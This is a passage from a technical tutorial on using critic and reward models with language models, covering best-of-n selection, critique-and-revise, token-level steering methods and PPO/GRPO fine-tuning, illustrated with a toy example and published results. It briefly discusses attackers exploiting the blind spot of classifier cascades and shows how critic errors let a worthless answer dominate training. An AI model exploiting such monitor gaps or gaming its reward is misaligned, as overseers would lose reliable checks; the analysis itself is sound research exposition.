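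$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar z_s/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. Tokens that look harmless get very little weight, so the shared paragraph can keep its low score. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop the response.

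Averaging the probe's score with a separate classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and a classifier shared fewer errors than two classifiers did. The researchers chose the weights for the average on the same data they used to report the result, though equal weights did almost as well. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason to let it escalate an exchange but not refuse it.

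In a cascade, the larger classifier never checks anything that the first stage passes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers might exploit this weakness, and they had not tested their classifiers against people targeting them directly. The 198,000 queries against the later system were such a test, but of only one cascade with a probe.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ samples $n$ answers independently and returns the one the critic scores highest, so it needs no threshold. It returns an answer even if all $n$ are bad, so a developer may want to reject the top answer if it scores below a threshold.

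The probability of each result follows from one observation: the highest of $n$ scores is no greater than some value only if all $n$ scores are no greater than it. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one draw scores no higher than answer $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. As long as no two answers have the same score, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

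$$p_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

For the toy case with $n = 4$:

| Answer | $F^-(y)$ | $F(y)$ | Best-of-4 probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.416 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.344 |

Best-of-4 raises the mean score from 0.4 to 1.10, at a KL divergence of 0.47. The target distribution $p^*$ with the same divergence ($\beta$ = 0.85) has a mean score of 1.15, so best-of-4 comes close to the best possible result at that divergence without computing $Z$ or training the policy.

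Another common measure is the win rate, the probability that the best-of-n answer scores higher than a single new draw from the reference model. If scores are continuous, ties have probability zero. The $n$ candidates and the new draw are then $n + 1$ independent draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to have the highest score. The new draw is highest with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the win rate is

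$$1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The win rate $n/(n+1)$ is 80% for $n = 4$, 94% for $n = 16$ and 99% for $n = 99$, so most of the gain comes from the first few draws. When answers can tie, $n/(n+1)$ is only an upper limit. In the toy case with $n = 4$, the selected answer wins 60% of the time and ties 29% of the time, which gives a win rate of 74% if each tie counts as half a win. The critic decides which answer wins in all of these figures, so even a critic that gave random scores would achieve the full $n/(n+1)$, although people judging real quality would see no improvement.

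Papers often state the KL divergence of best-of-n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. That formula is exact only when scores are continuous and each answer has a negligible probability. To derive it, replace each answer's score by its rank $u$, the fraction of the reference model's answers that score lower. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

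$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step uses the fact that the remaining integral equals $-1/n$.

When there are only a few possible answers, each one covers a whole interval of ranks. C covers the ranks from 0.9 to 1, where the density for $n = 4$ climbs from 2.9 to 4. The formula includes this climb in the divergence, but every rank in the interval stands for the same text, so the only change for C is that it becomes 3.44 times as likely. Averaging the density within each interval cannot raise the divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound. In the toy case, the bound is 0.64 and the true value is 0.47.

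The gap can be much larger. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, and the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69. The formula keeps growing with $n$ and gives 1.84 at $n = 16$. They also prove that if no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. The formula is therefore accurate for long answers with many wordings and a moderate $n$, but poor for yes-or-no questions. Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward against divergence, where an overestimate makes best-of-n look worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose an alternative estimate that uses the reference probability of the returned answer. It averages 0.56 in the two-answer example, which is closer to the true value but still too high.

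Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, measured the effect of reranking with human raters. Qwen2.5 models of five sizes translated text, and a critic with about half a billion parameters picked from up to 1,024 candidates. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English–Japanese segments for each setting. The translation model has to process the prompt only once, but the compute needed to write and score candidates grows in proportion to their number.

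| Policy | One draw | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The gains are large, especially for the small models, which had the most room to improve, and the human ratings show that selection improved more than the critic's own score. But 50 segments is a small sample, as the reversed order of the two smallest models with one candidate suggests. The raters also assessed results only for 1 and 1,024 candidates, so their ratings do not show how much of the gain fewer than 1,024 would bring.

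### Critique and revise

A critic that writes comments can help the policy repair an answer that a filter would discard.

1. The policy answers the prompt.
2. The critic judges the answer and writes a critique.
3. The policy reads the prompt, its first answer and the critique, and writes a new answer.
4. The software returns the new answer or starts another round.

If the critique in the toy case turns A into C half the time and leaves B and C alone, the final answer is A with probability 0.35, B with 0.20 and C with 0.45. The mean score is 1.10, the same as for best-of-4, but this method needs only two answers and one critique per prompt.

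A bad critique can spoil a good answer. Accuracy after revision equals the original accuracy, plus the share of answers that the revision corrects, minus the share that it breaks. A useful critic must therefore both recognise correct answers and give good advice about wrong ones. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that these abilities can conflict in training. They first taught a Qwen2.5 policy to follow critiques, then froze its weights and trained only the critic by reinforcement learning. When the critic's reward depended only on the policy's answers before and after revision, the critic became either too cautious, leaving errors in place, or too aggressive, leading the policy to abandon correct answers.

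Their solution has two stages. At first, the critic earns a reward of 1 when its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise. Training then switches to the reward

$$r = r_{\text{revised}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{verdict}},$$

where $r_{\text{revised}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is correct and $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is the reward from the first stage. A KL penalty keeps the critic close to its first-stage version. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter policy on three sets of mathematics problems.

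| Problem set | No critic | Critic trained only on example critiques | Critic after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% |

On AQuA, the critic trained without reinforcement learning lowered the policy's accuracy. Even with the fully trained critic, mistaken verdicts kept accuracy much lower than it could have been. When Xi and colleagues supplied the correct verdict on each original answer, accuracy rose to 63.1% on MATH and 78.3% on AQuA.

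They also report that several rounds of answer, critique and revision, followed by a majority vote, beat a vote among three times as many plain answers. The comparison is fair on compute, but no critic chose among the plain answers, so best-of-n with a good verifier might have done as well. The training also needs an answer key, so the method suits mathematics better than open-ended writing.

### Answers the policy almost never gives

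Even with a perfect critic, neither a threshold nor best-of-n can return an answer that the policy hasn't sampled. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples.

Ziegler and colleagues ran into this limit on a small scale. With the baseline classifier, 4 of 5,000 prompts produced no acceptable sentence in 100 draws. With the most heavily trained classifier, the number rose to 13. The classifiers may have rejected some of those sentences wrongly, but the user gets no output either way. In the translation experiment, 1,024 draws from the 3-billion-parameter model still earned a lower rating than one draw from the 72-billion-parameter model.

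A weak policy can also produce errors that the critic does not detect. Tan and colleagues had the models translate into Icelandic, which most of them handled badly, and many candidates slipped into unrelated languages such as Chinese. The critic did not penalise this. As the number of candidates grew, its scores rose, but overlap with human translations fell for every model except the largest.

Critique and revise is less restricted, because the critique becomes part of the prompt. An answer that the policy would almost never give unprompted may become likely once a comment points out the error. But the policy still has to be able to act on the comment. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, the 7-billion-parameter policy solved 19.4% alone, and the critic from Xi and colleagues raised accuracy by only two percentage points.

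## Steering generation token by token

Steering applies the critic while the policy is still writing, whereas best-of-n and threshold filters act only on complete answers. At each step, the software raises the policy's probabilities for tokens that tend to lead to high-scoring answers, lowers the rest, and samples the next token from the result. This method needs only one answer from the policy, but it requires the critic to judge unfinished text.

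### The rule for the next token

The target distribution $p^*$ already determines how large each adjustment should be. Let $s$ be the prefix, $t$ a candidate token, and $st$ the prefix with that token added. Under $p^*$, the answers that begin with $s$ have a total probability of

$$\sum_{y\ \text{begins with}\ s} p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(s)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,s\right],$$

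where the average is over the ways the reference model might complete $s$. Now define the value of a prefix as

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,s\right].$$

The total is then $p_{\text{ref}}(s)\,e^{V(s)/\beta}/Z$. Dividing the total for $st$ by the total for $s$ gives the probability of the next token:

$$p^*(t \mid s) = p_{\text{ref}}(t \mid s)\,\frac{e^{V(st)/\beta}}{e^{V(s)/\beta}}.$$

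The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the software can multiply each reference probability by $e^{V(st)/\beta}$ and rescale the results to add up to 1. The value of a complete answer is its score.

In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the value of prefix `x` is 0 and the value of prefix `y` is $\log(2/3 \times e^1 + 1/3 \times e^2)$, or about 1.45.

| Choice | Reference probability | Value | Product | New probability |
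|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.353 |
| `y` | 0.300 | 1.45 | 1.283 | 0.647 |
| B, after `y` | 0.667 | 1 | 1.812 | 0.424 |
| C, after `y` | 0.333 | 2 | 2.463 | 0.576 |

The generator now starts with `y` 65% of the time instead of 30%. It returns B with probability 0.647 × 0.424 = 0.274 and C with probability 0.647 × 0.576 = 0.373, which are the target probabilities. Computing $V$ exactly still requires the impractical sum over all possible answers, so $V$ has to be estimated.

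This $V$ differs slightly from an ordinary value function, which would give `y` its plain average score of 1.33. With 1.33 in the formula, the probability of `y` would be 0.62 instead of 0.65. The gap widens when $\beta$ is small, because the exponential gives more weight to the best completions. At $\beta = 0.5$, the correct probability is 0.91 and the plain average gives 0.86. Most practical methods still use the plain average because it is easier to learn. A few high-scoring samples can dominate an estimate of the exponential average, since at $\beta = 1$ a completion that scores ten points above another gets about 22,000 times the weight.

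The rule also assumes that the software draws the next token at random. If it always took the token with the largest product, it would choose `y` and then C every time, and the KL divergence would be 2.30 instead of 0.335.

### Why a reward model misjudges a prefix

Applying an existing reward model to each prefix has two problems. The model was trained only on finished answers, so training did not constrain its scores for text that stops mid-sentence. Even if those scores were sensible, they would estimate how good the prefix is as a complete answer, whereas steering requires an estimate of how good the answer is likely to become. For example, "There are three reasons" is useless as a complete reply to most questions, though it is often a good way to begin.

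ARGS (Khanov and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless uses a reward model in this way. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that adds each of the policy's most likely next tokens to the prefix, appends an end marker, and scores each result with the reward model. The end marker makes the text look more like the training data, but it also makes the reward model score the answer as if it stopped there.

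The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ARGS on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, using 100 prompts from each of two benchmarks. ARGS raised the average score on harmful requests from −6.47 to −3.51 but lowered it on general instructions from 1.81 to −9.57. Wang and colleagues found that ARGS raised the average reward in all four of their main settings, which used 8-billion-parameter policies. They scored the outputs with the same reward model that did the steering, whereas Hu and colleagues used a different one. The policies differed too, so the cause of the disagreement isn't clear.

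### Other ways to score a prefix

FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier, instead of borrowing a reward model, to estimate from a prefix the probability that the finished text will have some attribute, such as being about politics. It then applies Bayes' rule to each possible next token, multiplying the token's ordinary probability by the classifier's estimate after adding it. The product is proportional to the token's probability given that the text will have the attribute.

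This is the same rule as before with a particular choice of score. If $r(y) = \beta \log P(\text{attribute} \mid y)$, then $e^{V(s)/\beta}$ is exactly the probability that a completion of $s$ will have the attribute. Suppose the attribute in the toy case is "scores at least 1". The classifier should give `x` a probability of 0 and `y` a probability of 1, so the generator always starts with `y`. This gives the same distribution as the threshold filter, without the repeated draws. (DIRECTOR, a related method, trains its classifier jointly with the language model.)

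A perfect FUDGE classifier would have to know what this particular policy tends to write next. CriticControl, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, gets that information from the policy's own samples:

1. The frozen policy completes a prompt, at a high temperature so that its samples vary.
2. A reward model scores the finished text.
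3. The critic predicts a value for every prefix of that text.
4. Training moves each prediction towards the predictions that follow it and, ultimately, towards the final score.

In the toy case, the prediction for `y` settles near 1.33. The policy is frozen, so the correct values don't change while the critic learns them.

Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on a GPT-2 model, with 140 combinations of prompt and topic. Human raters judged whether each text was on topic. The researchers used a larger GPT-2 model to measure perplexity, which is high when the wording is improbable.

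| Method | On topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no steering | 16% | 14.1 |
| FUDGE | 78% | 69.1 |
| CriticControl | 89% | 17.2 |

Measured by perplexity, FUDGE is far less fluent than CriticControl, but people noticed a smaller difference. In direct comparisons of fluency, they preferred CriticControl 46% of the time and FUDGE 34% of the time. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

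Controlled Decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to general human preferences. Wang and colleagues' version samples ten responses to each prompt from the policy, scores them with a reward model, and trains a value function on the results. During generation, the software adds each candidate token's predicted value, divided by $\beta$, to its log-probability.

Another approach is to build the reward model so that its score splits into a part for each token. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) do this in *GenARM*. Their reward model has the form of a language model with its own next-token probabilities, $\pi_r$, and the score of an answer is the sum of their logs:

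$$r(y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

It learns from ordinary preference pairs, with a Bradley–Terry loss on the totals. To generate a token, the software multiplies the two models' probabilities:

$$p(t \mid s) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(t \mid s)\;\pi_r(t \mid s)^{1/\beta}.$$

One pass of the reward model covers the whole vocabulary, just as one pass of the policy does.

Xu and colleagues prove that for any reward model, there is a $\pi_r$ whose total scores differ from the original ones only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect $p^*$. But the proof concerns the scores of whole answers, and the formula for single tokens can still deviate from $p^*$. In the toy case, the matching $\pi_r$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, so it gives `y` a probability of 0.91. The product rule then starts with `y` 81% of the time instead of the correct 65%. The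 error arises because $\pi_r$ sums the probabilities of the completions of `y` without weighting them by how likely the policy is to write each one.

GenARM still did well in tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, 300 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge. It won 65% of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26%. Against direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes the policy itself on preference pairs, it won 48% and lost 45%. ARGS won only 24% of its comparisons with DPO.

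| Method | Source of the prefix score | Critic work for each token generated |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Classifier of the finished text's attributes | One estimate per candidate token |
| CriticControl | Value function learned from the policy's samples | One estimate for each of ten candidates |
| Controlled Decoding | Value function learned from the policy's samples | One estimate per candidate |
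| ARGS | Reward model applied to the prefix | One call per candidate |
| GenARM | Reward model that splits over tokens | One pass for the whole vocabulary |

A decoder can also avoid prefix scores by completing each candidate and scoring the result, but this is slow. Xu and colleagues timed Transfer-Q, which tries ten candidates for every token and generates 20 more tokens after each. It took 131 seconds to produce 128 tokens, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS and 7.3 for GenARM.

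Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, use completions more sparingly. They add random vectors to the policy's internal state just before it computes token probabilities, generate several complete answers, and score them with an ordinary reward model. They then average the random vectors, giving more weight to those that produced high-scoring answers, and repeat the process around the new average. They report higher rewards than best-of-n for the same number of samples. The method combines steering with selection, because it returns the highest-scoring answer found. An earlier method, RE-Control, adjusts the same internal state with a value function, but that function was trained on data collected using 349,000 prompts.

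### Training a value function that distinguishes tokens

The simplest way to train a critic as a value function is to have it predict a response's final reward at every prefix of that response. Averaged over many responses that share a prefix, this gives the correct expected reward. But beyond the first few tokens, almost every prefix in a dataset occurs only once. Hu and colleagues found that critics trained this way gave nearly the same value to every token after the opening. Such a critic may predict the final reward quite well but not help choose the next token.

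Their alternative requires only the average prediction over a response to match its reward:

$$L = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V(s_t) - r(y)\right)^2,$$

where $s_t$ is the prefix after $t$ tokens and $T$ is the length of the response. For a three-token response with a reward of 2, predictions of 1, 2 and 3 have zero loss, as do predictions of 2, 2 and 2. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and steering at every token, the new loss raised the average score from 12.99 to 16.25 on harmful requests and from 3.13 to 5.53 on general instructions.

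It is less clear what the new critic has learned, because predictions of 3, 2 and 1 would also have zero loss. To find out, Hu and colleagues inserted "Banana elephant purple" into the middle of responses. The new critic valued those words 4.8 standard deviations below the surrounding text, compared with 1.3 for the older kind. This shows that the new critic is sensitive to bad text, but not that its predictions are expected rewards. A true value function would also stay low after the nonsense, because the response can't recover from it.

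### A case where Controlled Decoding didn't help

Wang and colleagues intended to improve on Controlled Decoding, but they couldn't get the original method to work with Llama3-8B-Instruct, one of their two main policies. They trained a value function for this model on 10,000 prompts with ten responses each and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. With scores from the Skywork reward model, the average reward fell quickly as they steered more strongly. With scores from another reward model, UltraRM, the best setting raised the average reward by only 0.06, which they considered indistinguishable from noise. Doubling the training data didn't help, nor did other learning rates and network designs.

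The same procedure did help Qwen3-8B, raising its average reward from 2.76 to 3.09 on HH-RLHF and from 2.95 to 3.10 on a second dataset. Llama3-8B-Instruct could be steered too, however, since ARGS raised its average reward on HH-RLHF from −0.24 to 1.87. The reward model evidently contained useful information that the value function had failed to learn. Wang and colleagues suggest that the learned values may not carry over because the Llama model responds differently to the training and test prompts, but they didn't test this explanation.

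Wang and colleagues call the failure a fundamental limitation of Controlled Decoding in this setting. That seems too strong, because Hu and colleagues successfully steered smaller Llama models with value functions. Hu's critics were full language models as large as the policy, trained on about 117,000 responses, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a network on the policy's last hidden state. The safer conclusion is that a good reward model doesn't guarantee a good value function, and that a developer has to check the value function separately for each policy.

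Where Controlled Decoding did work, Wang and colleagues improved it by changing the scores before training. For each prompt, they set a threshold based on the policy's samples and used an S-shaped curve to push scores above it towards a fixed maximum and scores below it towards zero. On the second dataset, this raised Qwen3-8B's average reward from 3.10 to 3.37, measured on the original scale.

### Reducing the number of critic calls

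A critic that scores candidates one at a time would need 30 million calls to score a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at every step of a 300-token answer. Almost every method therefore scores only the policy's most likely candidates. Ten candidates per step would require 3,000 calls. Steering then can't promote a token outside the top ten, but such tokens are usually poor continuations. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of candidates for ARGS from 10 to 20, the time per response rose from 29.5 to 54.7 seconds and the average reward fell from 3.23 to 3.20.

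Scoring blocks of text instead of single tokens also reduces the number of critic calls. The policy writes several short continuations, the critic scores each, and the software keeps the best and continues from there. Hu and colleagues tested a version with 16-token blocks that keeps two partial answers and tries four continuations of each. A 256-token answer then needs 128 critic calls, compared with 2,560 for ten candidates at every token. But the policy has to write about eight times as much text, so this method suits a critic that needs a lot of compute compared with the policy.

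The software can also steer at only some positions. In the middle of a common phrase, the policy gives nearly all the probability to one token and there is little for a critic to decide. Hu and colleagues measure the policy's uncertainty by its entropy,

$$H(s) = -\sum_t p_{\text{ref}}(t \mid s)\log p_{\text{ref}}(t \mid s),$$

and call the critic only when the entropy is above a threshold. This worked better than choosing positions at random, steering only the opening, or using the policy's attention patterns. The best threshold was usually around 1.0, which is roughly the entropy of an even choice among three tokens.

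High entropy doesn't always mean a choice matters. In the toy case, the first choice has an entropy of 0.61 and the second, after `y`, has 0.64. Steering only the first choice raises the mean score from 0.40 to 0.86, while steering only the second raises it to 0.47. An entropy threshold between 0.61 and 0.64 would miss the more useful first choice, and a threshold of 1.0 would skip both. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

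In the main experiments, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the best results. The evaluator was a reward model from the same series as the one that supplied the training scores, so the two may share some errors. For this reason, GPT-4o also rated answers to 100 general instructions from 1 to 10.

| Base model | No steering | Every token | Selected tokens | Developer's instruction-tuned version |
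|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

The Qwen3-4B results are a good reason not to rely on reward scores. Steering every token raised the model's average reward score from 2.39 to 9.70 but barely changed its GPT-4o rating. Steering only selected tokens improved both. The advantage of selective steering didn't extend to harmful requests, where GPT-4o rated steering every token slightly higher for two of the three models.

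### When to steer and when to select

Steering is most clearly useful when an answer can go wrong in several places and the critic can recognise each mistake as it happens. Suppose an answer has four parts, and the policy writes each part well half the time. One complete answer in 16 is good throughout, so a set of eight answers contains a good one 40% of the time. If the software instead tries eight versions of each part and keeps a good one before moving on, it succeeds 98% of the time with the same amount of generated text.

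This calculation assumes a perfect critic and independent parts. If the value of a step becomes clear only later, as in a proof that takes an unusual route, steering by early scores may discard the right path. Selecting among finished answers is safer in such cases. Selection also works when the developer can see only the policy's text, while steering generally needs access to its token probabilities or internal state.

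The experiments suggest that steering takes less computation than writing several answers and choosing the best, with some reservations. Hu and colleagues found that steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8. They estimate that the critic's work equals about two passes of the policy per token, compared with eight passes to write eight answers, and they count this as a fourfold saving. Including the policy's own pass makes it three against eight. They also used their value function to choose the best of the eight answers, and a reward model designed for finished answers might have chosen better. Xu and colleagues gave best-of-16 a conventional reward model, and GenARM still achieved higher win rates with policies of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The critics all had 7 billion parameters, so steering added relatively little computation for the largest policy, which wrote one answer instead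 of 16.

The main risk is a loss of fluency. Best-of-n returns text that the policy generated normally, and with 16 answers its KL divergence can't exceed 1.84, however bad the critic is. Steering has no such limit, because each token adds to the total divergence. If errors in the critic's values contribute 0.05 per token, they add 12.8 over 256 tokens without improving the answer. A smaller $\beta$ magnifies every error. If the critic overrates one token by half a point relative to another, the odds of choosing it over the other rise by a factor of 1.6 at $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 at $\beta = 0.25$.

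Xu and colleagues report that ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses got longer. When Wang and colleagues increased the strength of ARGS on Qwen3-8B, the average reward kept rising, but GPT-4 judged the steered answers at least as good as the unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this decline in judged quality but lowered the reward score.

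Steering also can't make up for a policy that writes poorly. The Llama base models that Hu and colleagues tested repeated themselves far more than the Qwen models, and steering brought the Llama models level with their instruction-tuned versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty. The critic could only choose among continuations to which the policy already assigned high probability, and many of these were repetitive in the Llama models.

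## Using the critic's scores to fine-tune the model

Fine-tuning uses the critic only during training, unlike filtering and steering. It changes the policy's weights until the policy is likely to produce a good answer on its first sample. The basic loop has four steps.

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, usually several times each.
2. The critic scores the answers.
3. An optimiser changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
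4. The updated policy answers a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

The methods differ mainly in the third step. Most of them use the loss from the first section, $L(y) = -w(y)\log p(y)$, with different weights. When the critic only picks answers for supervised training, $w$ is 1 for the answers it keeps and 0 for the rest. In policy-gradient training, $w$ can be any number, including negative numbers, so the policy also learns from its bad answers.

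### Training on the critic's picks

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the policy trains on the answers that pass the critic's threshold. With a threshold of 1 in the toy case, the policy learns to match the threshold filter's mean score of 1.33 while drawing only one answer, where the filter draws 3.3 on average.

A second round with the same threshold would change nothing, because every answer now passes. Expert iteration, which repeats the cycle with the improved policy, therefore needs a rising standard or harder prompts. Repetition helps most with prompts that the policy rarely solves. If the policy solves a prompt 1% of the time, 16 samples have a 15% chance of including a correct answer. If training on other prompts raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%, so the critic more often has a correct answer to select.

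The developer can also train the policy on the winner of each best-of-n draw. *Faster WIND* (2024) explains that this "best-of-n distillation" avoids drawing n samples for every request. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares the distribution that such a policy imitates with the RLHF target $p^*$. Both distributions are the reference distribution multiplied by a weight that rises with the score. Because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, raising C's score from 2 to 50 would leave the distilled policy unchanged, but $p^*$ would then put nearly all its probability on C.

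Repeated distillation changes the policy quickly, because the best of four draws from a best-of-4 policy is the best of 16 draws from the original. If each round of training copies its target exactly, the toy case develops as follows.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | A | B | C | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.240 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.182 | 0.815 | 1.81 |
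| 3 | 64 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.00 |

Three rounds use 12 draws per prompt in total but have the same effect as choosing the best of 64 draws. The critic's errors compound just as quickly. The probability of D, the worthless answer to which the critic gives a score of 12, rises from 0.01% to 34% after six rounds and 81% after seven.

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train the policy to imitate best-of-n draws from an anchor model that is itself updated during training. Training on the winners alone minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,p)$, which penalises the policy for missing answers that best-of-n would give. BOND instead minimises a weighted sum of this term and the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_n)$, which penalises the policy for giving answers that best-of-n would avoid. Sessa and colleagues report that BOND outperformed other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks with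 Google's Gemma models.

### Why the critic need not be differentiable

Training a neural network normally involves calculating how a small change in each weight would change the final score. Sampling text interrupts that calculation because a small change in the policy's weights changes its probabilities smoothly, but the sampled token either stays the same or switches to a different one.

Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem by changing the probabilities of whole answers. The average score is $\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)$, and its gradient with respect to the policy's weights is

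$$\nabla \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p(y) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log p(y).$$

The first step works because the score of a given text doesn't depend on the policy's weights. The second uses $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. The result is an average over the policy's own answers, so software can estimate it from samples. The software has to differentiate only the policy's log-probability and can treat the critic's score as a plain number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that this number can also come from a preference model, a unit test, a mathematical verifier or a rule. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), Cao, Shu and colleagues even used GPT-3.5 as a critic through OpenAI's API.

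The disadvantage is that the policy learns only from the answers it samples. In the toy case, a set of four samples contains no C 66% of the time.

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, argue that policy gradients make better use of each sample than supervised fine-tuning, which only ever sees good answers. But multiplying by the raw score can mislead the optimiser. If the critic's scores for A, B and C were 10, 11 and 12, every sample would push its own answer up, including A. Subtracting a baseline $b$, such as the average score, fixes this without changing the gradient on average, since

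$$\sum_y p(y)\,b\,\nabla\log p(y) = b\,\nabla\sum_y p(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The score minus the baseline is called the advantage. PPO and its successor GRPO differ mainly in where they get the baseline.

### PPO

PPO trains a value function alongside the policy and uses it to compute an advantage for each token. In the simplest version, the advantage is the change in value that the token causes. Before training, the toy policy's average score is 0.4, and the prefix `y` has a value of 1.33. When the policy samples B, the token `y` has an advantage of 1.33 − 0.4 = 0.93, and the choice of B after it has an advantage of 1 − 1.33 = −0.33. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to start with `y` but less likely to continue with B. Implementations usually blend this estimate with one that uses the final score, because an inaccurate value function would otherwise bias the advantages.

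PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch. Let $\rho$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and let $\hat A$ be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

where "clip" forces $\rho$ into the given range. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the advantage is 1.5. When the token has become 1.3 times as likely, the first term is 1.95 and the second is 1.8. The minimum is 1.8, and it stays at 1.8 if $\rho$ rises further, so the optimiser has no reason to go on. With a negative advantage, the incentive disappears once the token has lost a fifth of its probability. Without some limit, an optimiser could go on lowering the log-probability of a bad answer indefinitely.

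The software usually applies the KL penalty by subtracting $\beta \log(p(y)/p_{\text{ref}}(y))$ from the score $r(y)$, token by token. At $\beta = 1$, when the toy policy reaches its target distribution, C is 3.73 times as likely as before, so its penalised score is 2 − log 3.73 = 0.68. B's is 1 − log 1.37 = 0.68. A has become less likely, so its penalty is negative and raises its score from 0 to 0.68. Because the three penalised scores are equal, all the advantages are zero, and on average the updates stop.

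### GRPO

In 2024, researchers at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which avoids the cost of a value function by using a group average instead. The policy answers each prompt $G$ times, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage, and the rest of the update resembles PPO's.

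Suppose four samples in the toy case are A, A, B and C. Their scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2 have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83.

| Sample | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| A | 0 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 1.25 | 1.51 |

(Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which makes these advantages about 13% smaller.)

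Suppose the logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into token probabilities, can be adjusted at each choice. One step of size 1 along the gradient averaged over the four samples raises the probability of starting with `y` from 0.30 to 0.51 and the probability of continuing with C from 0.33 to 0.44. The KL penalty has no effect on this first step because the policy still equals the reference model. The policy now gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.49, 0.29 and 0.23, and the mean score rises from 0.40 to 0.74. Although B has a positive advantage, its probability after `y` falls because C has a larger one.

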